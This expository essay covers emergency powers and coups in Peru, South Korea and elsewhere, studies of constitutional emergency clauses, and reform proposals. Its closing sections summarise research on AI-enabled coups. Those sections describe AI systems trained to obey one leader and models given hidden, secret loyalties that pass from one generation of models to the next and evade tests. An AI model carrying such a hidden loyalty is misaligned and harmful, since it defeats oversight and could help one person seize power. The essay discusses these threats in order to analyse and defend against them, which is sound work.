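| Public opinion | About 20 percent approved of Yoon | Above 80 percent approved of Fujimori | 66 percent disapproved of Castillo |
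| Legislature | Voted in two and a half hours, with soldiers in the building | Shut out, and met elsewhere without effect | Voted within about two hours |
| Result | Martial law lifted after six hours | Rule by decree | President removed the same day |

Castillo was easier to stop because he acted on a day when legislators had already planned to meet. Fujimori had troops at Congress from the start, whereas Yoon's arrived more than an hour after his speech. Public opinion, military support and preparation all favoured Fujimori and worked against Castillo, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most.

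In 2019, President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress, arguing that its conduct amounted to a second refusal of confidence, although it had not formally refused. Military commanders and most of the public backed him, and Peru's Constitutional Tribunal later upheld the dissolution by four votes to three. The army may have found his legal argument good enough, or it may have followed public opinion again.

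### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers have helped stop other seizures of power by refusing to take part. In April 1961 French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance.

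In both cases, soldiers could see that others opposed the seizure, and obeying an order to attack would have made them responsible for many deaths. A plan that used machines instead of soldiers would not face this obstacle.

But refusal can also help the people seizing power. When rebel troops marched into Berlin in March 1920 to install Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, senior army commanders refused to order their men to fire on them, and the elected government fled. A general strike and civil servants' refusal to work for Kapp brought him down within days. Soldiers who refuse one order may also obey later ones. Peru's army would not help Castillo, but it helped suppress the protests that followed his removal, in which about fifty people died.

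### How far these cases support the coordination theory

Clear constitutional rules were not enough to prevent seizures of power. Peru's rules on dissolving Congress were about as clear in 1992 as in 2022, and South Korea's rule on lifting martial law was much the same in 1980 as in 2024, yet in both countries the earlier seizure succeeded and the later one failed. The armed forces' choices fit all four outcomes. That explains less than it seems to, because a leader whose army obeys him has already done most of what a seizure of power requires, and it is harder to explain why the army obeys.

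Posner and Vermeule's explanation, public opinion, fits the outcomes for Fujimori, Castillo and Yoon but not for Chun, who took power despite fierce public opposition. However, South Korea in 1980 was far from the kind of rich democracy they have in mind.

The best evidence that the written rule mattered comes from a short period that night in Seoul. Soldiers were pushing toward the chamber at 12:41 and left after the vote at 1:01. Yoon was equally unpopular at both times, but the vote had changed the situation. Its meaning was clear because Article 77 already specified how many members had to support it and what had to follow. The soldiers might have given up soon anyway, since they could hardly have cleared the chamber without hurting people on live television. Still, the timing is what the coordination theory would predict. The episode also counts against Schmitt, because others lawfully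 ended the emergency against Yoon's will.

Castillo's fall gives the theory less support. Congress removed him for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase so vague that legislators have argued for years about what it covers, but it was enough that day because almost everyone already opposed him. Clarity probably matters most in close cases like South Korea's, when people who would resist are unsure whether others will join them.

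All these cases are known because a leader tried to seize power, and most are famous because the attempt succeeded or failed dramatically. They exclude any president who counted the likely votes against him and dropped the idea, though such a case would be the strongest evidence that the rule worked.

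## Cross-country evidence on emergency clauses and proposals to redraft them

Comparing many democracies gives a better idea of how risky emergency rule is than studying famous seizures of power, because most emergencies end without a coup or a purge. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent.

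### Emergency rule and democratic decline

The data on decline come from V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which uses expert ratings and runs from 0 to 1. V-Dem's researchers generally counted a fall of at least 0.1 as substantial, whether it took one night or several years. A summary in Good Authority gives 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Lührmann and Rooney matched these with records of declared emergencies from two other sources. They also adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, to avoid simply comparing poor countries with rich ones.

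How much a 75 percent increase matters depends on the risk without an emergency. If all 60 countries had been democracies for all 43 years, 54 declines would mean a risk of about 2 percent a year. Many became democracies later, so the true rate was somewhat higher, but 2 percent is a convenient assumption. A 75 percent increase would raise the risk to 3.5 percent, so between one and two more of every 100 democracies under emergency rule would start to decline each year. That increase is small for a country that declares an emergency over a flood, but considerable for one that governs this way for a decade, because its chance of decline over the ten years would be 30 percent instead of 18.

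None of this proves that emergencies cause the decline, since leaders who already want to dismantle democracy have more reason to declare them. The table shows how much this could distort the result, using 20,000 hypothetical years of democratic government in which emergencies do no harm. Would-be autocrats are in power for a tenth of those years. The risk of decline is 11 percent a year under them and 1 percent under other leaders. They keep an emergency in force 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for other leaders.

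| | Years under an emergency | Declines in those years | Other years | Declines in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be autocrats | 900 | 99 | 1,100 | 121 |
| Other leaders | 3,600 | 36 | 14,400 | 144 |
| Total | 4,500 | 135 (3.0 percent) | 15,500 | 265 (1.7 percent) |

Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare emergencies, so decline could be 75 percent more likely in emergency years even if the emergencies had no effect. Adjusting for wealth and inequality cannot remove this problem, because no dataset records what leaders intend. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. The estimates of 59 and 75 percent cover the same number of countries and the same years, and the gap between them is another reason to treat the figure as rough.

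Leaders can't choose when natural disasters happen, so emergencies declared over them help show whether a declaration itself harms democracy. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events inside the country were. So a declaration alone probably does little damage. However, riots and coup attempts can harm a democracy directly, and they give a leader a better excuse than a flood does for arresting opponents. Peltz's result therefore fits both the view that bad leaders exploit emergencies and the view that bad crises cause decline.

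### An index of emergency powers

The 75 percent figure is an average over countries with strict emergency clauses and countries with lax ones. To compare the clauses themselves, Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution on six elements.

| Element | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The government or its head can declare an emergency | The legislature or another body, such as a court, declares it |
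| Approval | Nobody has to approve | The legislature or a court has to approve |
| Grounds | "Internal security" or "general danger" is enough | Only war or a natural disaster qualifies |
| Dissolution | The government can dissolve parliament | Parliament stays in place |
| Rights | The government can suspend all rights | It can suspend none |
| Censorship and property | The government can censor the press and take property without due compensation | It can do neither |

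The first three elements determine how politically difficult it is to declare an emergency, and the others determine how much the government gains by doing so. Each element counts equally, and the total runs from 0 for the tightest limits to 1 for no limits. Ghana scored 0.14 at independence in 1957 and 0.51 under its 1969 constitution.

By these rules, Weimar's Article 48 would score above 0.8. The president could declare an emergency alone, needed no prior approval, could cite a threat to public security, and could dissolve the Reichstag. The score would be the same for Ebert and Hindenburg, because the index measures only what a leader may do on paper. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Bjørnskov and Voigt also sorted constitutions into six groups by similarity, and Hungary's falls in the one they call "strong legislature", with West Germany's Basic Law and South Africa's 1996 constitution.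 Hungary's legislature did have a strong formal role, but it posed no threat to a party that held two thirds of its seats.

The index also leaves out how an emergency ends and whether courts can review it, the two things reformers care about most. Bjørnskov and Voigt do report that in 1979 a little under 19 percent of constitutions limited how long an emergency could last and required the legislature's consent to extend it. By 2017 almost 36 percent did. The permitted grounds for an emergency have also widened. National disasters justified one in about 7 percent of emergency clauses in 1950 and in more than a third by 2017.

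### When governments break the emergency rules

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classed 115 of 853 declared emergencies, or 13.5 percent, as unlawful. The rest may still have done harm, because a government can follow every rule in a clause that grants it broad powers, or have its legislative majority rewrite the clause first.

Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, although Madison wanted two chambers because each would restrain the other. Bjørnskov and colleagues based the two-chamber finding on only 97 emergencies, all reactions to domestic events, so a few unusual countries could have produced it.

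Another, less worrying explanation is that each additional required step gives governments another chance to break the law. If governments skip any required step 7 percent of the time, 7 percent of emergencies will be unlawful under a constitution with one step and 13.5 percent under a constitution with two, even though the governments are equally law-abiding. A constitution that set no limits would have no unlawful emergencies. This cannot fully explain the results, since the study also found more unlawful emergencies where the constitution allowed more grounds for declaring one, which should make it easier to stay within the law. Perhaps vague grounds attract leaders who then overstep other limits.

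The pandemic partly reversed the pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that both better rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses raised the risk. A possible reason is that breaches are easier to find in countries with a free press, working courts and published rules. Another is that governments that normally need parliament's consent had to act before they could get it, as Israel's did. Neither implies that those governments were trying to seize power. In many countries, legislatures, courts and regional governments kept checking the executive throughout the pandemic, which happens less often when the threat is terrorism or war.

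### Whether stronger powers save lives

The usual argument for emergency powers is that they let governments act faster. The index's creators tested this with natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After adjusting for income, population, type of government and other differences, they found more deaths relative to the number of people affected where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association. How easy it was to declare an emergency made no significant difference overall.

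Bjørnskov and Voigt read this as evidence that governments use the extra powers for other purposes. They checked whether disaster-prone countries write more permissive clauses and found no sign of it. But the association between permissive clauses and deaths was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If emergency powers caused the deaths, the association should have been stronger when governments were using them. Permissive clauses may instead be more common in countries with some other trait, such as unaccountable officials, that makes disaster relief worse. The study is still evidence against the claim that broad powers save lives, since that benefit should have appeared in the data.

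Earlier findings on repression also conflict. In *"Constitutional Promises" and Repressive Reality*, Christian Davenport (1996) found less repression in countries whose constitutions had an emergency clause. In *Are Constitutional State of Emergency Clauses Effective?*, Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe (2004) found more human rights abuse where the clause constrained the executive more tightly. Countries with a history of abuse may write stricter clauses in response, which would make the clauses look harmful.

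### How long constitutions and term limits last

A clause can restrain people only while its constitution is in force. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, estimated that half of all national constitutions written since 1789 had ended by age nineteen, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 3.6 percent a year. Constitutions lasted longer if they were detailed, fairly easy to amend, and written with the participation of many groups. The finding on detail supports the coordination theory, which predicts that clear rules are easier to defend. The finding on amendment suggests that too much entrenchment can backfire, because politicians who cannot change one clause may replace the whole constitution.

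Term limits are a better test of whether leaders obey a rule they dislike, because the date is precise and the temptation to stay is strong. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Mila Versteeg and colleagues, 2020) found that about a third of presidents who had reached their limit since 2000 tried to stay longer. None ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, and others got courts to reinterpret it, delayed elections or installed a loyal successor. When attempts failed, it was usually because of broad public resistance, and courts seldom stopped them.

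Since then, the Central African Republic removed its two-term limit in 2023, and in 2024 Togo moved the real power from the presidency to a new office without a term limit. El Salvador's constitution barred immediate re-election, but in 2021 judges newly chosen by President Nayib Bukele's legislative majority reinterpreted it to let him run again. The legislature abolished the limit in July 2025. In Senegal, by contrast, when President Macky Sall postponed the election due in February 2024, the Constitutional Council overruled him amid street protests, and he left office that April.

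Most presidents leave on time, even though a determined one has several ways to stay that look lawful. This is a better record than sceptics of written rules would predict. But some of those who left may have been tired, ill or sure to lose, and the departure of a president who gave up nothing by leaving is weak evidence that the rule works.

### The Roman model

The Roman Republic's practice of giving emergency powers to someone other than the official who invoked them is still one of the best older ideas for improving emergency clauses. The consul who named a dictator normally chose another man, who then outranked him, so the consul had little to gain from exaggerating a threat. Under Weimar's Article 48, by contrast, the president both judged whether there was an emergency and received the powers.

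By custom, a dictator was supposed to resign as soon as he had finished his task. Cincinnatus, by tradition, went back to his farm after about two weeks. That story comes from historians who wrote centuries later, and many recorded dictators had routine duties such as holding an election. Ordinary use of the office ended in 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war, and his term had no fixed end. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. The office kept its title through these changes but no longer separated the power to declare the danger from the power to rule during it.

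A modern country can copy the Roman separation by letting the legislature declare an emergency and the executive deal with it. Few do, though the share of countries that explicitly give this decision to the legislature rose from about 4 percent in 1979 to 10 percent in 2010, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. A legislature can still be eager to declare an emergency if the president's party controls it, so this arrangement only partly reproduces the Roman incentive against declaring one.

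### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) concentrates on ending emergencies. Writing after the attacks of September 2001, Ackerman feared a cycle in which every new attack produced harsher permanent laws. He preferred to give the government strong powers that would be hard to keep. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that, Congress would have to approve the emergency every two months by a growing majority. The table applies his percentages to the full membership of a 435-seat chamber.

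| Period after Congress first approves | Share needed | Votes needed | Members who can end it by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 percent | 261 | 175 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 percent | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 88 |

Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to secret information. Because the majority needed to extend the emergency rises over time, the opposition's judgement would count for more the longer it lasts.

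Past votes give an idea of how the scheme would have worked. Trump's border emergency would have failed at once, since only 182 representatives voted to keep it. Turkey's parliament approved Erdoğan's emergency in July 2016 by 346 votes to 115, out of 550 seats. That is more than the 330 votes needed for 60 percent but fewer than the 385 needed for 70 percent, so with the same support the emergency would have lasted about four months, ending in November, well before the referendum of April 2017. Hungary's enabling law of March 2020 received 137 of 199 possible votes, enough for 60 percent but three votes short of 70 percent.

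This is the best argument for Ackerman's idea, but both governments could have changed the rule. Fidesz had the two thirds it needed to amend Hungary's constitution, and Erdoğan's allies had enough votes to put amendments to a referendum. A 70 percent requirement gives little protection if two thirds can repeal it. Ackerman wanted to enact his American scheme by ordinary statute, which a later Congress and president could repeal with simple majorities, though they would have to do so openly.

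Requiring rising majorities for renewal would not have helped in El Salvador. The constitution limits an emergency to 30 days at a time, but the legislature declared one against gangs in March 2022 and had renewed it more than forty times by the end of 2025. Bukele's party and its allies hold 57 of the 60 seats, far more than the 48 needed for an 80 percent majority. The emergency is also popular because homicides have fallen sharply, although the police have jailed tens of thousands of people with little chance to contest their detention.

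Ackerman's scheme could also err in the opposite direction, by letting 88 representatives end an emergency while the danger was still real. Congress could then pass ordinary laws for a long conflict, which might be better than years of emergency rule, but it would have to agree on them quickly.

### Replies to Ackerman

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to his sharp division between normal times and emergencies. They thought the ordinary constitution could handle a crisis if courts and officials kept arguing over what it allowed. A separate emergency regime might interrupt this argument when people needed it most, and habits formed under that regime could outlast it. The threat of terrorism also has no obvious beginning or end.

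The surveillance that began in 2001 supports their point about habits, but it also gives reason to doubt their faith in ordinary law. The government never invoked a separate emergency constitution, yet the argument over what the law allowed still took place in secret for years. An open declaration with a deadline might have forced members of Congress to discuss the programme.

In *The Priority of Morality* (2004), David Cole objected on moral grounds to Ackerman's proposal to let the government detain people for up to 45 days without the evidence normally required, partly to reassure a frightened public. Cole thought it wrong to lock up people who may well be innocent so that others would feel safer, even if the detainees were compensated, as Ackerman proposed. He also doubted that legislators would protect the detainees, who would mostly be foreigners or members of unpopular minorities.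 He put more trust in courts, which have often been timid during crises but have later rejected many emergency measures.

This is Weingast's problem of the spared group. The 88 members who could end the emergency would have to risk looking weak on terrorism for the sake of people who often cannot vote. Ackerman could answer that presidents detain such people anyway. The Bush administration held José Padilla, an American citizen, in military custody without trial for more than three years, calling him an enemy combatant. A 45-day limit would have been better for him. Still, Cole's objection concerns the detention power, and a legislature could require rising majorities to extend an emergency without granting that power.

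### South Africa's clause and the disaster statute

South Africa's 1996 constitution comes closer to Ackerman's scheme than any other constitution in force. In the 1980s the apartheid government had ruled under repeated states of emergency and detained thousands of people without trial. The constitution's drafters wanted to make this hard to repeat.

Under section 37 of South Africa's constitution, an emergency requires a threat to the life of the nation, and the declaration must be necessary to restore peace and order. The declaration lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time and only after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's 400 members, or 201 votes, and every later one needs 60 percent, or 240. India's 44th Amendment requires two thirds of those voting each time, a threshold that is stricter at the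 start but doesn't rise with later extensions.

Section 37 also lets courts decide whether a declaration or an extension is valid. Some rights, including life and human dignity, stay fully in force. If the state detains someone without trial, it must publish the person's name within five days, and a court must review the detention within ten.

No government has yet declared an emergency under this clause. In March 2020 ministers instead responded to the coronavirus by declaring a state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but a minister can extend it by a month at a time without a vote in parliament. This one lasted until April 2022. The government imposed a curfew and banned the sale of tobacco and, at times, alcohol.

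The choice was defensible because the disaster law does not suspend any rights, so people could challenge the restrictions in court. A court did find the tobacco ban unlawful, after it had ended. But the government was able to restrict daily life for two years without ever having to win 240 votes. A more demanding emergency clause makes any easier statute more attractive, as happened in Austria in 1933. A reform that covers only the constitution's emergency clause may therefore do little to change the government's options.

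### Expiry bills in the US Congress

American reformers have concentrated on the National Emergencies Act. Since Congress lost its legislative veto, reformers have tried to make emergencies end without a vote. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019. It would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it, and they would have to renew their approval each year. Committees in both chambers approved similar bills in 2024 with support from both parties, but Congress did not pass them.

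Under a 30-day rule, Trump's border emergency would have lapsed on 17 March 2019, months before his administration ordered the use of $3.6 billion in military construction money for the wall in September. The rule might have done less to stop a president who spent the money or moved troops in the first week.

The main bills leave a large gap by keeping the old rules for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. They do so because sanctions often last for years and Congress does not want to vote on each of them annually. But most emergencies now in force rely only on IEEPA, and the 2025 tariffs relied on it too until the Supreme Court ruled against them. A bill could narrow the gap by letting sanctions on foreign governments continue while requiring a vote on measures that mainly affect people in the United States.

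Such a bill also needs the president's signature or two-thirds votes in both chambers. Each party has the least interest in passing it while its own president holds office. Delaying the new rules until after the next presidential election might help, because neither party would know whose president they would restrain.

### Gross and openly illegal action

Oren Gross rejects the search for a better clause. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he argues that officials facing an extreme danger should sometimes break the law, provided they admit it publicly. The public can then approve their conduct through a pardon, re-election or a statute that protects them from liability, or punish them through prosecution, lawsuits or impeachment.

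Gross argues that bending the law to fit an emergency does lasting damage. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the principle now lay about "like a loaded weapon" for any official to pick up. Gross reasons that an openly illegal act creates no such precedent. He expects officials to break the law only when the need is overwhelming, because they cannot know beforehand whether the public will forgive them.

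Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. After the Civil War began, he enlarged the army and suspended habeas corpus while Congress was out of session. In July he told Congress that he had taken some of these steps "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military orders that August but did not authorise the suspension of habeas corpus until March 1863.

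Machiavelli's warning about the habit of breaking rules applies to this plan. The public that judges the official is the same frightened public that wanted him to act, and it may care little about the people he harmed. The plan depends above all on honesty, because the public has nothing to judge until officials confess, and most leaders prefer a legal excuse. Bush's lawyers wrote a secret memo, Fujimori claimed that he had to save the country from a corrupt Congress, and every president in Versteeg's study who tried to outstay a term limit used some legal procedure. Congress later shielded the phone companies from lawsuits, but only after a newspaper had exposed the wiretaps.

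### Matching the proposals to the data

The statistics give the most support to limiting what a government may do once an emergency exists. Broad powers to suspend rights were associated with more deaths in disasters, and nothing in that study suggests that narrower powers would have increased the death toll. The smaller sample of unlawful emergencies also gives some support to narrowing the grounds for declaring an emergency. Peltz found abuse less likely where the country had an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate, and a suitable emergency clause. This finding supports South Africa's court review, Ackerman's opposition-led committees and Cole's case for courts, though the advantage of courts disappears if a leader can capture them.

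Second-chamber approval does worse than its supporters would expect. The data offer no evidence that it prevents abuse, though they do not show that it causes abuse either, because an extra requirement gives governments another rule to break. Reformers with limited political influence should probably pursue court review first.

Researchers have not properly tested expiry dates or rising majorities. The index omits both, no country has adopted Ackerman's full scheme, and South Africa has never used its version. The votes in Turkey and Hungary suggest that such rules would matter most against leaders with a solid but limited majority. They would not constrain Bukele, who has 57 seats. Testing Gross's model would require a record of which leaders admitted breaking the law and what happened to them, which the counts of unlawful emergencies do not include.

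Rooney's *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019) already provides better data on the rules, coding the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. Researchers could use these data to compare how emergencies ended under different rules, but they would still have to include ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt's index covers only constitutional clauses, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish a country whose strict clause prevents emergency rule from a country like South Africa, whose government managed two years of a pandemic under an ordinary statute.

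## How AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation

In Peru, Alberto Fujimori needed an army to keep Congress shut, and in South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol needed soldiers to drag legislators out of their chamber. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader with sufficiently advanced AI might need almost nobody's help to seize power. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No such systems existed when they wrote in April 2025, but they thought it plausible that some would within five or ten years.

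They describe three routes to a coup. Each gets past different rules and does away with different people.

### Machines that obey one leader

The most direct way to remove the need for other people's cooperation is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put one person's instructions first. Davidson and his co-authors call such systems "loyal", which here means only that developers have trained them to behave this way.

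Written rules limit what a commander may order. In many countries, soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders and can face trial for obeying them. According to Forethought, today's military AI simply follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. If a machine also replaces the operator, the duty to refuse remains in law, but nobody carrying out the order is bound by it.

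AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation even if nobody plans a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state argues that he commands the armed forces, so the robots should obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

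Emergency powers make careless deployment of AI more likely. Forethought expects that a pandemic, a natural disaster or political unrest could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under such powers, with little oversight. The machines would remain even if the emergency ended on schedule. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other units from intervening, so robots would not have to make up the whole army.

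### Secret loyalties

Someone could also build this obedience in without telling anyone. An AI system with a secret loyalty would pass its tests and do its job while advancing the interests of a person its users did not know about.

Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the person most likely to use AI to seize power without other people's cooperation. He would first replace the staff who develop new models with AI systems that follow his instructions. Those systems would then train the next generation of models to be secretly loyal to him, and each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next. An army might eventually buy weapons that run on one of these models, and he could then take command of them.

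This route bypasses the rules on who commands the armed forces, as well as the procurement rules and security tests meant to catch tampering. It replaces the engineers who would otherwise have to do the work and could refuse or tell a journalist.

Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought considers this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would currently be very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Whether that remains hard depends on whether detection methods keep up and whether outside auditors can examine the models and their training data. Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used in training, and that companies store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that others can check for later changes.

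### Capabilities that few people have

The third route requires only that a small group control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, note that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders know little about their use. They warn that a company could accumulate power there undetected. They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and European Union and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover internal use, so some existing rules may apply to it.

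A group with exclusive access to advanced AI could hack an army's autonomous weapons or design and build its own. Raising a private army used to take a long time and many people, any of whom could have reported it. Those people helped enforce the laws that keep military force in the state's hands, but a company with automated research and factories could build an army without them.

Exclusive access to AI could also help a head of state get around constitutional limits by finding loopholes others have missed or by creating the conditions for an emergency. In one scenario, a president uses AI to carry out a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Prosecutors accuse Yoon of trying to provoke a crisis by sending drones over Pyongyang, but he would have needed officers to fly them.

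Anthropic considered its 2026 model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible because fewer people would have to work together to cause targeted disruption. Keeping a dangerous model from the public protects people from criminals, but it also limits its capabilities to fewer people. Forethought proposes sharing such capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators from all the major parties, and having more than one of these groups monitor how the capabilities are used.

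Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, though he called the number "very made up". The estimate is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 people, each of whom has a 95 percent chance of complying, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 percent. If machines take over 15 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining 5 people all comply is 77 percent. The chance rises because the leader depends on fewer people, even though each is as likely to refuse as before.

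The number of people needed can fall much further than this. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by an American law professor, gives Project Maven, the US military's AI programme for analysing video, as one example. It lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000.

But people do not decide independently. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as an attempt to convince all soldiers that it will succeed. Soldiers generally want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others do. Plotters seize radio stations to announce that they have already won, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government,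 as long as they did not know that the others preferred it too.

Suppose we change the illustration slightly, so that nine times out of ten everyone expects the order to succeed and complies. The tenth time, people expect resistance, and each has only a 50 percent chance of complying. On average, each person still complies 95 percent of the time.

| | Independent decisions | Linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
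| All of 20 people comply | 36 percent | 90 percent |
| All of 5 people comply | 77 percent | 90 percent |
| At least 5 of 20 people refuse | 0.3 percent | 9.9 percent |
| All of 5 people refuse | Almost never | 0.3 percent |

If one refusal is enough to stop an order, a leader benefits when people tend to obey or refuse together, and it then hardly matters whether he needs 20 people or 5. But leaders can often replace someone who refuses. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order.

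If a leader can replace up to four people, he fails only when at least five refuse. This happens about 10 percent of the time with 20 people whose decisions are linked, but 0.3 percent of the time with only 5. Automation therefore helps such a leader mainly by making mass refusal less likely, because too few people are left for refusal to spread.

Copies of a single AI model behave even more alike than soldiers do, because they have the same training. If one copy obeys a given order, the others probably will too. This could be disastrous or very useful, depending on how the developers trained the model.

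### Emergency powers with AI

Rozenshtein, a professor who previously worked on national security at the Justice Department, focuses on a president who may never need to stage a coup. In an October 2025 lecture, he describes five ways AI could enlarge presidential power, mostly within existing law and without systems far more advanced than today's.

The first is emergency powers. Rozenshtein argues that courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, so the main restraint has been that emergencies end. He expects this restraint to weaken because foreign attackers can use AI to find weaknesses and strike continually, which would give presidents a permanent reason for emergency rule.

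In one hypothetical example, a foreign government uses AI to attack the power grid, banks or water supply. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and his own constitutional powers. AI systems begin monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may be over in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, so it is ready for the next emergency. Later, the president's own AI systems might assess whether a threat exists.

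Rozenshtein overstates how temporary emergencies used to be. As he notes, more than 40 national emergencies were in force when he spoke, and the oldest had lasted for decades. Courts are also less predictable than he suggests. He used Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down.

His point about the monitoring systems is stronger. Most proposals for better emergency clauses concern when legal authority ends. But once a government has built a system that can watch every transaction, it needs only a new legal basis to turn it back on, and the American tariffs show how quickly lawyers can find one. A sunset clause for such a system would have to require officials to delete the data and shut the system down, and someone outside the executive to confirm that they did.

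### Control of the bureaucracy

Rozenshtein considers control over the government's own employees the most dramatic mechanism. The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Supporters of the *unitary executive theory* conclude that the president must be able to control everyone who exercises this power, and the Supreme Court has moved toward their view in cases about dismissing officials.

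In practice, no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Those employees can delay an order or interpret it narrowly, and often they do not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues and has to leave the rest to others.

AI could change this by monitoring what employees do. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies, according to Rozenshtein. The team later asked employees to list what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. The same technology could search their messages for signs of disloyalty. Meta could not have prevented the team from using Llama, because anyone can download and run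 it.

Rozenshtein also imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies could use it to check every memo against the president's preferences. The model could even produce a presidential position on subjects the president may never have thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels.

Such a model could undermine laws that give a decision to someone other than the president. For example, tariffs under Section 201 of the Trade Act depend on a trade commission's findings. If the commission's staff had to run their drafts through the president's model, the commission would still hold hearings and publish a finding, but the conclusion might be the president's. This could happen without any official refusing or resigning, and the public might not notice.

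The evidence for this mechanism is still thin, because sorting emails is much simpler than running agencies. Slow officials also don't always protect the law, since they can obstruct policies that voters chose. Rozenshtein wants the government to use AI to provide faster and fairer services, but he argues that some bureaucratic friction also prevents tyranny, and that AI could remove this friction without anyone deciding to.

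### Enforcement, propaganda and the double black box

Rozenshtein's other three mechanisms are perfect enforcement, information dominance and secret military decisions. Perfect enforcement matters because legislators often set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to concentrate on serious cases. If AI can detect every expired visa or minor tax error, a president can apply the law far more severely than Congress intended without changing it. Forethought adds that a leader could use the same capacity to target opponents selectively.

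Information dominance means that the government floods public debate with messages tailored to each reader. The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech, and until now the cost of writing and sending messages kept the volume down. Such flooding would be especially damaging if Weingast is right that people resist a violation only when they expect others to recognise it too. Neighbours who each receive a different account of the same scandal would find it hard to expect this of each other.

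In discussing military decisions, Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps legislators, judges and the public from examining the system.

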